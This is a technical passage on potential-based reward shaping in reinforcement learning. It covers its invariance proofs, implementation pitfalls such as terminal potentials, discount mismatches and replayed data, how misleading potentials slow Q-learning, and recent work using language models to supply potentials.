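In their test, each environment had two levers, one paying out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the inner agent had ten pulls. To encourage the agent to stick with a lever that paid out, the researchers counted its pulls of whichever lever paid out first. The outer learner found good strategies sooner and still reached the optimal one when this count was used as a potential. When the count was used as a plain reward instead, the learner settled on agents that kept pulling that lever even when it was the worse one.

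The guarantee preserves the optimal way of learning, which may never find the optimal policy for the environment the agent is in. The paper gives the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed with reliable food worth 21. A nearby bush has something better one time in ten, and going there carries a penalty of 5. If the caterpillar discounts the future heavily, the Bayes-optimal choice is to stay on the weed, and shaping preserves that choice even in the environments where the bush is better.

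#### The approximate guarantee

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer wants a good final policy for one environment. For this setting, Lidayan and colleagues require a potential that is bounded and never falls during training. They prove that for any tolerance, there is a point in training after which every policy optimal under the shaped reward comes within that tolerance of the best base return.

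The shaping terms for an episode telescope, so the agent's policy can affect their sum only through the potential at the end. If the potential is bounded and never falls, it must eventually almost stop rising, and from then on no policy can gain much by raising it. The theorem does not bound how long this takes. A potential that can rise by 100 in total can rise by 1 or more at most 100 times, but years of training could pass between two of those rises.

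The smallest example has 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10, with γ = 0.9. The potential is the number of different levers tried so far. After k levers, a new one earns a shaping reward of 0.9(k + 1) − k and an old one earns 0.9k − k, so a new lever earns 0.9 more. Once the agent has tried all 100, every pull has the same shaping reward of −10, and only the base reward distinguishes the levers. Shaped agents explored more than unshaped agents and still settled on the rewarded lever. Agents with a plain bonus for varied pulls kept switching away from it.

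They also used Mountain Car, a task in which a car in a valley must first back up one slope to gain enough speed for the other. Each step costs 1 until the car reaches the goal. The researchers tried three rewards that used the car's distance from the bottom of the valley:

- As a plain bonus, the distance helped the car climb early in training, but the agent then learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus.
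- As an ordinary potential, it preserved the optimum but did not speed up learning, possibly because rolling back down brought negative rewards.
- With a smoothed version of the greatest distance so far as the potential, rolling back cost the agent much less, and it learned to reach the goal sooner than without shaping.

Some bonuses have no natural measure that only rises. Prediction error goes up and down, so Lidayan and colleagues suggest splitting curiosity into two parts. An ordinary potential uses the errors of a fixed model to mark unfamiliar states. A second potential records the best accuracy that the learning model has reached on a fixed set of transitions. Television static cannot keep raising that accuracy, so the agent does not benefit from watching it forever. The designer can replace the fixed model and the set of transitions, but only between episodes. Unlike PBIM or ADOPS,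 which can be applied to an existing bonus, this approach requires someone to redesign each bonus by hand.

### What the repairs leave open

All of these methods preserve the optimum of the base reward, so if the designer specified that reward wrongly, they also remove the effect of a bonus that happens to correct the mistake. In the boat race described earlier, circling returned 11.96 and finishing 8.1. A plain bonus of 5 for finishing would add 4.05 after discounting, which would raise the return for finishing to 12.15 and make it the better choice. PBIM would cancel this bonus, and PIES would fade it out. ADOPS, with accurate critics, would subtract just enough to make finishing slightly worse than circling.

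The repairs also depend on training going well. PIES needs enough training after the advice has been removed, and ADOPS needs good critics and a learner that converges. In ADOPS, the critics learn from a reward that changes whenever they change. Bahrpeyma's review treats as unresolved the general question of how fast a shaping signal can adapt without destabilising the learner.

On Montezuma's Revenge, the plain bonus outscored PBIM, GRM and PIES, although it has no guarantee of preserving the optimal policy. The proofs for those three methods concern the policy an agent would reach if learning succeeded, and a correction that preserves that policy can still prevent the agent from ever getting near it.

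## Implementation conditions that the proof depends on

Code can add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) on every step and still lose the guarantee. The proof requires the discounted sum of these terms to cancel down to −Φ(s₀). Whether it does depends on the potential of the last state, the discount factor the learner uses, and, if the potential changes over time, which version the code uses for each term. A mistake in any of these leaves an extra term in the return without raising an error. If that term depends on what the agent does, it can change the optimal policy.

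### The potential of the last state

After n steps, the shaping terms add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), and the first term approaches zero only in a run that never ends. Grześ (2017) points out in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that this term remains when an episode ends, and that the agent's choices help determine the final state.

Suppose γ = 1 and the agent starts in a state with potential 0, one step away from two terminal states. The left one gives a reward of 0 and has potential 2, while the right one gives a reward of 1 and has potential 0. Shaping adds 2 to the left return and nothing to the right, so the shaped returns are 2 and 1, and the agent prefers the worse state. If the designer sets both terminal potentials to zero, the returns are 0 and 1 again. In Grześ's example, one terminal state has reward 0 and potential 1000, and the other has reward 100 and potential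 10. The agent chooses the worse one for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

The mistake is easy to make because a function that computes a potential for every state also computes one for the last state. In the slides for his paper, Grześ contrasts the correct rule with two similar ones. The first, proposed in his doctoral thesis, gives no shaping reward on the step into the goal. This only moves the problem back one step. If the state just before the left ending has potential 2, the agent receives 2 for reaching it, and no later step subtracts it. The second, from the 1999 paper, requires zero shaping for actions taken in the goal state. The agent takes no actions there, so this rule doesn't determine which potential to use for the step into the goal.

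Under the correct rule, the last step earns −Φ(s), which can look like a bug. The final move into the goal on the four-state road earned −9 for this reason. With negative potentials, the last step earns a positive reward, even when it kills the agent. In the lava task of *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, one potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. Halfway along, a step into lava earns about 0.5 in shaping, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over the whole episode, shaping gives dying no advantage, because the discounted shaping total is the same whether the agent dies or reaches the goal. A designer who lowers the lava's potential to discourage the agent is in effect adding a penalty for dying, which belongs in the base reward.

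Some tasks also allow a nonzero terminal potential. Grześ also shows that without discounting, if every run terminates, all terminal states can share any constant potential C, because every run then has the same C left over. With discounting, the leftover also depends on when the episode ends. If C = 10 and γ = 0.99, an episode that ends after 10 steps leaves 9.04, and one that ends after 100 steps leaves 3.66. A positive constant therefore rewards the agent for finishing early, and a negative one rewards delay. The proof requires a leftover term that the agent's choices cannot change, and a terminal potential of zero always provides this.

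When several agents learn together, a non-zero terminal potential can create a new Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Grześ uses a two-step game in which the first agent chooses between a safe payoff of 9 for both agents and a second round, where both get 10 if their actions match and −10 if they don't. Without shaping, mismatching is not an equilibrium because either agent could do better by switching. But if the mismatched ending has a potential of more than 20 and γ = 1, mismatching returns more than 10, and neither agent gains by deviating.

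The leftover term is sometimes useful. R-max, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, plans as if any state it has rarely sampled were an ending with the highest possible value. Grześ shows that if these states have zero potential, shaping does not affect where R-max explores, however informative the potential function is. He therefore allows them any non-negative potential, which directs the agent towards the more promising ones. Once the agent has sampled a state often enough, R-max stops treating it as an ending, and the leftover term disappears. The task's real endings still need zero potential.

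### Episodes that stop on a timer

Most training code stops an episode after a fixed number of steps, wherever the agent is. According to Grześ, the state where the episode stops is terminal for that episode and must have a potential of zero, but it can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Müller and Kudenko (2025) give the same rule in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

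The navigation experiments in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* kept the usual potential at the time limit of 324 steps, which leaves a remainder of γⁿΦ(sₙ). With γ = 0.99, γ³²⁴ is about 0.04, so if no potential exceeds 1 in absolute value, the remainder changes the difference between two policies' returns by at most 0.08. That is small compared with the reward for reaching the goal, which was close to 1 for a quick route. But the remainder is small only because the episodes were long. With a limit of 50 steps, 61 per cent of the last potential would remain, and with γ = 1 all of it would.

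The right treatment also depends on what the time limit means. If it is part of the task, the return ends there and the potential should be zero. If it is only a convenience of training, a learner can bootstrap at the cut-off, adding its estimate of the return it would have earned by continuing. With exact values, that estimate is V(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ), because the learner has been training on shaped rewards. The end of the sum is then

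γⁿΦ(sₙ) + γⁿ[V(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ)] = γⁿV(sₙ),

and the potential cancels. In this case, the code should keep the usual potential. Setting it to zero while also bootstrapping would leave −γⁿΦ(sₙ), an error of the same size in the opposite direction. Either method works alone, but combining them does not.

### Two discount factors

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, state that the γ in the shaping term must be the same as the one in the learner's updates. The two numbers are often in different parts of a program, so someone can change one and forget the other. If the shaping term uses g and the learner uses γ, the sum has an extra part:

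(g − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …].

The agent is thus paid or charged on every step in proportion to the potential of the state it enters.

A common form of the mistake is to leave the discount out of the shaping term, which makes g = 1. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 is next to the goal in a state with potential 10, and the base reward for finishing is 5. With this shaping, finishing gives 5 − 10 = −5 and staying gives 10 − 10 = 0 on every step, so the agent does better by never finishing. With the correct formula, staying gives −0.1 per step, for a discounted total of −10. Finishing is then better by 5, as it is under the base reward.

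The opposite mismatch occurs when the shaping term uses γ = 0.99 but the return is undiscounted. The first section split F into two parts. The progress Φ(s') − Φ(s) still cancels in an undiscounted sum, but the per-step correction (γ − 1)Φ(s') does not. An agent that stands still where Φ = −1 therefore collects 0.01 per step, which adds up to 3.24 over 324 steps and keeps growing with the length of the episode. The table compares this with an agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps while its potential rises evenly from −1 to 0.

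| Shaping total (γ = 0.99 in F) | Summed without discounting | Summed with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in 20 steps | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Stand still until the limit at step 324 | 3.24 | 0.96 |

With discounting, the totals differ only by the remainder at the time limit, but without it, standing still earns a higher total than reaching the goal, even if the goal also gives a reward of 1. A learner that uses γ = 1 would therefore optimise the wrong totals. Even if the learner discounts correctly, its designer could be misled by a graph of undiscounted episode rewards or use those totals to choose which trained agent to keep. The effect also depends on the sign of the potential, since a positive potential makes the per-step term negative and so favours short episodes.

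Müller and Kudenko point out that adding a constant reward c to every step is the same as using a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). With γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.01 per step corresponds to a potential of −1. The terminal condition sets the potential to zero at the end of an episode, so the shaping reward on the last step is 1 instead of 0.01. Code that adds 0.01 on that step too can change the optimal policy, like the constant bonus in the earlier screen example.

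Even when both discounts match, the per-step shaping reward can have the wrong sign when the potential changes only slightly. Müller and Kudenko show that with positive potentials, an improvement smaller than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ produces a negative shaping reward. From a state with potential 50 and γ = 0.99, the potential must rise by more than about 0.5 for the shaping reward to be positive. From a state with potential −50, it can fall by up to about 0.5 and the shaping reward will still be positive. These wrong signs may slow learning but do not change the optimal policy. A designer who removes γ from the shaping term to correct them loses the guarantee.

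### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential as the agent learns, for example by using the agent's latest value estimates. Before 2012, the proofs covered only fixed potentials, and some researchers thought that a changing potential had to settle before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko proved that it doesn't. If Φₖ is the potential in use when the agent arrives in s, and Φₖ₊₁ the one in use when it arrives in s', the shaping term is

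F = γΦₖ₊₁(s') − Φₖ(s).

The agent receives γΦₖ₊₁(s') on arriving in s', and the next shaping term subtracts Φₖ₊₁(s') when the agent leaves. The discounted sum of the shaping terms therefore still reduces to −Φ₀(s₀).

One experiment tested the theorem with changing potentials in a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps. Each time the agent entered a state, the program gave it a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another version, the random potential lay between 0 and the state's distance to the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away from it. Neither potential ever settled, but the agents still learned the 41-step route, though more slowly than agents without shaping. The experiment supports the theorem for small tasks. It probably would not have revealed a mistake in the terminal potential, since the maze had only one goal and the agents did not discount future rewards.

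The theorem requires the program to subtract the potential that a state had when the agent arrived, even if that potential has since changed. Code that computes both terms of the shaping reward from the latest potential function often breaks this requirement. Suppose a designer uses novelty as the potential, with γ = 1. A new state has a potential of 1, and training on that visit lowers it to 0.5 before the agent moves on. The agent receives 1 on arrival and loses only 0.5 on leaving, so it keeps 0.5 for visiting a new state, as it would with an ordinary novelty bonus. Saving the potential on arrival and subtracting the saved value on the next step prevents this.

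If the potential is fixed, a designer can add Φ(s) to the learner's starting values instead of computing shaping rewards. Wiewiora proved in 2003 that the learner behaves the same either way, provided it stores its values in a table and chooses actions by the differences between their values. Devlin and Kudenko proved that this shortcut fails when the potential changes, because no starting values can account for later changes.

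Bahrpeyma sets out the assumptions of the 2012 theorem in more detail:

- The discount is below 1, and shaping changes neither the transition probabilities nor the base reward.
- Each potential is known at the time the agent needs it.
- In a task that never ends, one bound covers all potentials at all times. In a task that ends, the terminal potential does not depend on the agent's preceding action, and is usually zero.

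Bahrpeyma also cautions that it matters what the potential depends on. If it follows a fixed timetable, adding the time to the state gives an ordinary decision process, to which the theorem applies. If it depends on the learner's network or stored experience, the state would have to include those as well. He argues that an invariance result for this larger process does not establish that the optimal policies of the original task are preserved. The shaping terms along any single run still cancel, but an ordinary learner assumes that the same action in the same state has the same distribution of rewards each time, and that assumption no longer holds.

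### Replayed experience

Many learners store past moves in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. If the potential changes, a stored shaping reward may be out of date by the time the learner uses it. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two easily confused ways of updating it.

Suppose γ = 1 and two routes lead from s₀ to a goal with potential 0, one through state a and the other through state b. When the agent collected the data, a had potential 2, and s₀ and b had potential 0. The designer has since raised the potential of a to 5 and that of s₀ to 1.

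| Shaping rewards in the buffer | Route through a | Route through b |
|---|---|---|
| As collected | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Only the arrival terms updated | 5 − 2 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Both terms updated | 4 − 5 = −1 | −1 + 0 = −1 |

If the code updates only the arrival terms, the agent receives 5 for reaching a but loses only the old 2 on leaving, so the route through a gains 3 unrelated to the task. Even if the learner never replays a whole route, its estimate for s₀ will include this difference, because it builds that estimate from its estimates for the states that follow. Neither the 1999 theorem nor the 2012 theorem covers this case.

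If the code recalculates both terms with the current potential, the intermediate potentials cancel again, and both routes total −1 minus the new potential of s₀. This is ordinary shaping with a fixed potential, so the 1999 theorem applies for as long as that potential is in use. The next revision changes the shaped problem's values but not its optimal policies. For instance, when the potential of state a rises from 2 to 5, the correct value of every action in state a falls by 3, and the learner must adjust all its estimates.

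Leaving the stored rewards unchanged does not fully solve the problem either. Bahrpeyma points out that a batch from the buffer mixes transitions recorded under many potentials, so terms that should cancel may not. Suppose the agent reached state a by one path early in training, when a's potential was 2, and equally often by another path later, when it was 5. A learner that estimates one value for a averages the potentials subtracted on leaving a to 3.5. It then credits the early path with 2 − 3.5 = −1.5 and the later one with 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, although both should get zero.

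Learners that combine rewards over several steps before updating face the same risk within each group of steps. Either each step must have a matching pair of potentials, or the code must recalculate the whole group with one potential.

Bahrpeyma suggests keeping the potential fixed for a period, then emptying the buffer or giving old data less weight before changing the potential. This wastes experience the learner could have reused. Limiting how fast the potential changes would reduce the error but not remove it. Learners that train only on fresh experience avoid the buffer problem, but their rewards still change as they learn. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study comparing these options, so there is little evidence on which works best.

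Bahrpeyma gives a recent example of how hard it can be to tell which case applies. In a 2026 preprint, Müller and Kudenko use a vision-language model's preferences to learn a potential, retrain it periodically and recalculate the shaping rewards in the buffer. They cite the 2012 theorem for policy invariance. He could not tell from their description whether they update both terms. If they update only one, no theorem applies. If they update both, the 1999 theorem covers each version of the potential, but the 2012 theorem still does not apply.

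### The conditions together

| Condition | How code breaks it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The terminal potential is zero, or leaves the same remainder for every policy | It computes a potential for the last state as for any other | The agent may choose a worse ending because it has a higher potential |
| At a time limit, the potential is zero or the learner bootstraps | It does neither, or both | A remainder of size γⁿΦ(sₙ) survives: 4 per cent of the potential after 324 steps at γ = 0.99, but 61 per cent after 50 |
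| The shaping term and the learner have the same discount | It omits γ from the shaping term, or sums rewards without discounting | Each step pays or costs an amount proportional to the potential, so the agent may linger or hurry |
| Each departure subtracts the potential credited on arrival | It uses the latest potential for both terms | The agent keeps any fall in potential as a reward and pays for any rise |
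| Replayed moves have matching potentials | It updates only the arrival terms | Some routes gain reward that nothing cancels |
| The potential stays fixed while the learner trains on relabelled data | It keeps revising the potential and recalculating both terms | The optimal policies stay the same, but the learner's target values keep moving |

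## What finite training does with a misleading potential

Training with shaping can produce a worse agent than training without it, even when the base reward is right, every added reward has the potential form, and the code handles it correctly. The theorem describes the policy that learning would eventually reach, and training may stop before then. This problem affects even the simplest learners, which keep a table with one value for every action in every state, and neural networks add other complications.

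### A potential is a set of starting values

Q-learning is the standard learner of this kind. When action a leads from s to s' with reward r, the learner moves one table entry part of the way towards a new estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)].

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves, and the bracketed term is the error in the old estimate. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping this learner with Φ has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to its starting values and training it without shaping rewards.

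The proof compares two learners that go through the same sequence of moves. One receives shaping rewards and starts from values Q₀(s, a). The other receives none and starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Let Δ(s, a) be the total change in an entry since the start, and suppose that Δ has been the same in both tables so far, as it is before the first update. The shaped learner's next error is

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s', a') + Δ(s', a')] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a),

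and the unshaped learner's is

r + γ max [Q₀(s', a') + Φ(s') + Δ(s', a')] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s, a).

Φ(s') is the same for every next action, so it comes out of the discounted maximum as γΦ(s'). The two errors are then identical, so both entries change by the same amount. The same argument applies to every later step.

The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in s. The learners therefore behave identically if their choice of action depends only on the differences between values in the same state. This condition holds for the greedy rule, which always takes the highest-valued action, for the ε-greedy rule, which acts at random a fraction ε of the time and greedily otherwise, and for Boltzmann selection. It would not hold for a rule that stopped exploring once some value exceeded 5.

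Wiewiora concluded that anyone learning with a table of values should simply set its starting values. Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, do something similar with a neural network. They take a policy written by a language model, estimate the return it earns from each observation, and use that estimate as the starting value of every action there. The agent begins with estimates of which situations are promising but no preference between actions. When they trained the network on the advised actions instead, it tended to copy the policy's mistakes and had to unlearn them. Agents initialized from the return estimates learned faster than unaided ones even when Kadkol and Wong replaced some of the policy's skills with random actions, although the policy also guided part of the agents' exploration.

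For a table learner, a potential is a first guess that updates gradually replace. With α = 0.1, an entry's own starting value has a weight of about 1 per cent after 44 updates. An entry that the learner rarely updates keeps most of its starting value, however wrong that is.

### Two actions and a bad hint

In a simple example, γ = 1, the learning rate is 0.5 and the value table starts at zero. From the start state S, action L leads to state A and then to a reward of 0.5, while action R leads to state B and then to a reward of 1. The episode ends with the reward. R is better, but the designer believes L is better and sets Φ(A) = 2 and Φ(B) = −2, with Φ(S) = 0.

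The two steps after choosing L now earn 2 and 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, and the two after choosing R earn −2 and 1 + 2 = 3. The totals are still 0.5 and 1, as the theorem requires. But the learner updates its value for L on reaching A, before it has learned that leaving A earns −1.5. The first try of L raises its value from 0 to 1, and the second raises it to 1.125. The value then falls towards 0.5 but never below it.

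A purely greedy learner settles on L whichever action it tries first. If it tries L first, it never tries R, whose value stays at 0. If it tries R first, R's value drops to −1, so it switches to L. Without shaping, it would settle on the first action it tried twice, which would be the better action half the time if it broke ties at random.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Q-learning converges to the optimal values only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which a greedy learner doesn't do. Suppose L's value has settled at 0.5 and the agent begins to try R.

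| R's value after each try | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the misleading potential | −1 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.19 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Without shaping | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

With shaping, R needs six tries to overtake L, compared with four without it. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.05 acts at random in about one episode in 20 and picks R in half of those cases, so it tries R about once every 40 episodes. At that rate, six tries take about 240 episodes on average, and four take about 160.

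Making the potential worse adds few tries, because each update halves the remaining effect of the starting value. R would need 15 tries if Φ(B) were −1,000 and 26 if it were −1,000,000. A lower learning rate makes the same mistake last longer. With α = 0.1, the original potential raises the number of tries from 17 to 30.

The delay comes from bootstrapping. A learner that updated S from each episode's completed return would use targets of 0.5 and 1, and R would overtake L on its second try with or without this potential.

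The potential of S also affects learning, although it shifts both actions equally. If Φ(S) were 10, the first step would earn −8 through A and −12 through B. Each try would lower the value of the action the learner just chose, so even a greedy learner would switch between the two until it settled on R, after trying L six times. High starting values lead a learner to try every action, which here is enough to overcome the misleading potential.

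### Adding a constant to the potential

The 2025 paper by Müller and Kudenko examines this effect. Adding the same constant to the potential of every non-terminal state changes neither the designer's ranking of those states nor the optimal policy, but it can determine whether an agent learns the task in the time available.

When an action's value in a state is first updated, and all values still equal a common starting value Q₀, the value rises if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀ and falls if it is smaller. With γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = 1, the threshold is 0.05, so a step in the right direction that earns 0.03 lowers the value of that action, and the agent then tries a different one. With Q₀ = −1, the threshold is −0.05, so a step in the wrong direction that earns −0.03 raises the value of that action, and the agent repeats it.

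Even the optimal value function, V⋆, can be a poor potential for this reason. Müller and Kudenko used it as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid, where the agent had to travel from one corner to the opposite one. Agents whose values started at 1 or −1 did not converge within 100,000 steps. Agents whose values started at 0 found good routes quickly but took much longer to become reliable. Starting the values 0.01 away from 0 removed that delay.

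The proposed remedy is to add the constant r/(1 − γ) − Q₀ to the potential of every non-terminal state, where r is the reward for an ordinary step and Q₀ is the learner's initial Q-value. By Wiewiora's result, this is the same as starting an unshaped learner with Q-values of Φ(s) + r/(1 − γ), so Q₀ no longer matters. The term r/(1 − γ) is the return of an agent that never reaches the goal.

In their main grid experiment, Müller and Kudenko gave a tabular learner (ε = 0.05, α = 0.1, γ = 0.95) a potential based on its distance from the goal, which they call a perfect heuristic for this task. With a reward only at the goal, they tested starting values of −1, 0 and 1, each with several constants. For each starting value, the learner reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only with the matching constant.

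The results were less reliable when every step had a reward of −1. The matching constant for Q₀ = 0 is then −20, so the agent receives a shaping reward of about 20 on the last step of an episode, even when the 250-step limit ends the episode far from the goal. Some agents learned to return to a square where an earlier episode had reached the step limit. With the matching constant, runs either converged very quickly or did not converge within the training budget. Müller and Kudenko expect the stuck agents to find the goal eventually through random exploration, but policy invariance does not guarantee that they will find it any sooner.

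Scaling up the potential cannot replace the constant. For the step from a state s into the goal, the agent receives the goal reward minus Φ(s). If Φ(s) exceeds the goal reward, this total is negative, so an agent whose value estimates start at zero lowers its estimate of that step the first time it reaches the goal.

### What theory says about learning speed

Starting values that are too low can slow learning far more than they do in the L and R example. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that a learner whose values start below their correct level may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal. In deterministic environments, starting values that are too high keep this time polynomial.

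Suppose a goal lies at the end of a ten-step corridor, and the potential falls along the way, so the learner has come to prefer turning back at every step. If it acts at random 10 per cent of the time, it moves forward on one step in 20, and the chance of ten forward moves in a row is about 1 in 10 trillion. An agent that always moved at random would take about 100 steps on average to reach the goal. If γ = 1 and the only reward besides shaping is at the goal, the shaping rewards on any round trip cancel, so nothing the learner experiences before reaching the goal reverses its preference.

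Theory can also explain why good shaping helps. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, define a task's reward horizon as roughly how many steps ahead an agent must look to identify the best next action. In every state the optimal policy can reach, the returns over that many steps must favour the optimal action by a margin large enough to stand out from random variation.

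They also give an algorithm that tries every plan as long as the reward horizon from a state before fixing its action there. Its learning time grows exponentially with the reward horizon and depends on the number of states that good policies are likely to visit, not on the total number of states. In a deterministic task with four actions, the number of plans per state rises from 16 at a horizon of 2 to about a million at a horizon of 10.

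If Φ = V⋆, the horizon is 1, because the immediate shaped reward is enough to identify the best action. In the L and R example, the horizon is 2 with or without the misleading potential. Laud and DeJong's algorithm would learn equally well in either case because it tries all plans evenly. Q-learning, however, acts on its estimates before they have converged, so the potential misleads it.

A potential can also lengthen the horizon. Suppose the rewards of 0.5 and 1 arrive on the first step, and each path then continues for nine more steps. The potential is 2 along the worse path and −2 along the better one. Under the base reward, the better path is ahead from the first step, but with shaping the worse path looks better until the tenth step, so the horizon rises from 1 to 10.

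Laud and DeJong tested the idea with Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per episode. They gave it a shaping reward that had worked well before, after every action or as an average every 5 or 15 actions. The walker first averaged 11 metres after 1,400 episodes with immediate shaping, 2,700 with shaping every 5 actions, 4,500 with shaping every 15, and 7,000 with none. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reports that grid-world experiments also agreed with the theory. The walking results show that prompt, accurate feedback helps, but they do not measure the harm from inaccurate feedback.

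Littman and his co-authors (2022) suggest choosing among rewards that have the same optimal behaviour by either shortening a measure of the horizon or enlarging the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. Potential-based shaping leaves the action gap of the exact values unchanged, so any gain in learning speed must come from something other than a larger gap.

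*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) bounds a learner's regret, the total return it loses during training by not acting optimally. The paper does not analyse potential-based rewards. Its algorithm uses an estimate Ṽ of the optimal value function V⋆ to scale an exploration bonus and to cap the learner's value estimates at βṼ(s), where β must be large enough that V⋆(s) never exceeds βṼ(s).

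The cap lets the learner discard an action if the immediate reward plus the capped value of what follows is below V⋆(s). The learner can then ignore any states it could reach only through discarded actions. The main term of the regret bound grows with the square root of the number of remaining states, so ruling out half the states lowers that term by about 29 per cent, and ruling out 99 per cent lowers it by 90 per cent.

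In the L and R example, estimates of 0.5 for A and 1 for B would let the learner rule out L for any β below 2. The misleading estimate of −2 for B breaks the assumption, since no positive multiple of −2 reaches the true value of 1. An estimate of 0.1 for B would satisfy the assumption with β = 10, but if the estimate for A were still 2, A's cap would be 20 and the learner could not rule out L.

Gupta and colleagues ran their algorithm on small mazes, using estimates of V⋆ made by multiplying its true values by random factors. Moderate errors made little difference. Large ones slowed learning, especially in corridors, where only a few routes lead to the goal. These estimates still satisfied the assumption, so the results put no upper bound on the damage from a potential that points the wrong way. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based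 Reward Shaping*, call choosing the right potential an open challenge.

### Potentials written by language models

Researchers have begun using language models and vision-language models to supply the potential. Several papers from 2026 present policy invariance as protection against the mistakes these models make.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* multiplies a language model's progress score by a constant and uses the result as a potential. To check that wrong scores leave the optimal policy unchanged, the paper enumerates the policies of a three-state task under several potentials, one of them up to 20 times as large as the reward, and finds the same optimum each time. The check involves no training, so it provides no evidence about learning speed.

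The check also leaves out the condition that the terminal potential be zero. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 1 everywhere, the paper reports an optimal shaped value of 0.71, but a terminal potential of zero would give −0.1. The term left over from the nonzero terminal potential happened to favour finishing, whereas a terminal potential of −2 would have made looping forever the better choice.

In the same paper, agents trained for 30,000 steps on a grid task succeeded 9.3 per cent of the time with a language-model planner and 28.1 per cent without one. The shaping was switched off to save computing time, so this comparison does not test the potential either. The planner failed because the program never recognised any of its subgoals as complete.

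*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) provides more direct evidence, though with neural-network learners. A small vision-language model compares pairs of images from a simulated robot arm and labels one as closer to the goal. A second model learns a potential from these labels. Müller and Kudenko keep the potential below 0.9 so that reaching the goal, which is worth 1, still earns a positive reward.

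The vision-language models chose correctly 48 to 75 per cent of the time, depending on the task, while always choosing the same position would score 49.5 per cent. On three of the five tasks in the main comparison, adding the learned score directly to the reward interfered with learning a good policy. Agents that used the score as a potential learned faster than unshaped agents on all five. This supports the claim that the potential form protects against wrong advice, although the 2012 theorem that the paper cites does not strictly cover the changing potential used here.

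On two other tasks, where the model's answers were no better than chance, shaping still helped slightly. But these errors were probably mild. On the tasks where accuracy was lowest, the model chose the second image at least 80 per cent of the time. The program drew pairs in random order, so many of the errors would cancel out instead of consistently favouring the wrong states.

To test worse advice on a door-opening task, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that gave the right answer at a chosen rate, down to zero. Learning clearly improved once accuracy reached 60 per cent. The paper is inconsistent about accuracies below 50 per cent, saying that these agents tended to do worse than unshaped ones early in training but also that all the shaped agents outperformed the unshaped ones. Both could be true if the shaped agents caught up later, perhaps because the potential made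 them explore more widely. The agents learned to earn the base reward even when every answer was wrong. One task cannot show how slow learning might become elsewhere, for example in a long corridor.

*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that off-the-shelf language and vision-language models can judge progress well in two text-based household and science simulators. Seven models identified the more advanced of two situations 92.5 per cent of the time on average. They placed a situation correctly on a list of milestones 74.7 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for guessing.

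However, the theorem does not make the remaining errors harmless under their training method. The method computes shaping rewards with discount γ but adds them up with a smaller discount, γρ, so that intermediate progress keeps some weight in the return. In the L and R example, setting ρ = 0.5 would give L a return of 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 and R a return of −2 + 1.5 = −0.5. L would still have the higher return however long the agent trained, and R would become optimal only if ρ were above about 0.89. Zhao and colleagues report higher success rates than with outcome rewards alone in every configuration they tested, so accurate potentials can still be useful with this method.

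### A good hint can hide a wrong reward

In the L and R example, the mistake could instead be in the base reward. Suppose L is finishing a boat race and R is circling in a lagoon. The designer wants the boat to finish, but the base reward gives 0.5 for finishing and 1 for circling. The potential favours finishing, as the designer intended.

The numbers are the same as before, so the greedy learner settles on finishing. An ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.05 also keeps finishing until it has tried circling six times. If the designer starts watching after the value of finishing has settled but before the boat has tried circling, there is only about a 4 per cent chance that the boat will try circling six times in the next 100 episodes. The designer would almost certainly see a boat that races properly and could easily conclude that the base reward was correct.

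The effect fades because the potential influences the table only through its starting values. Each time the agent circles, the update replaces part of the low starting estimate with the reward the agent received. Eventually, circling is worth 0.5 more than finishing, as under the base reward, and the designer loses as much as without shaping. It may look to the designer as if extra training has spoiled a good agent.

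Many training programs reduce ε over time. If exploration stops before the sixth try, the boat keeps finishing for the rest of that run, and the fault may appear only when someone trains another agent for longer or with more exploration. Stopping early on purpose would preserve the good behaviour only while the agent had too little experience of circling. Comparing the base returns of finishing and circling by hand would still reveal the fault.

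### Harm during training

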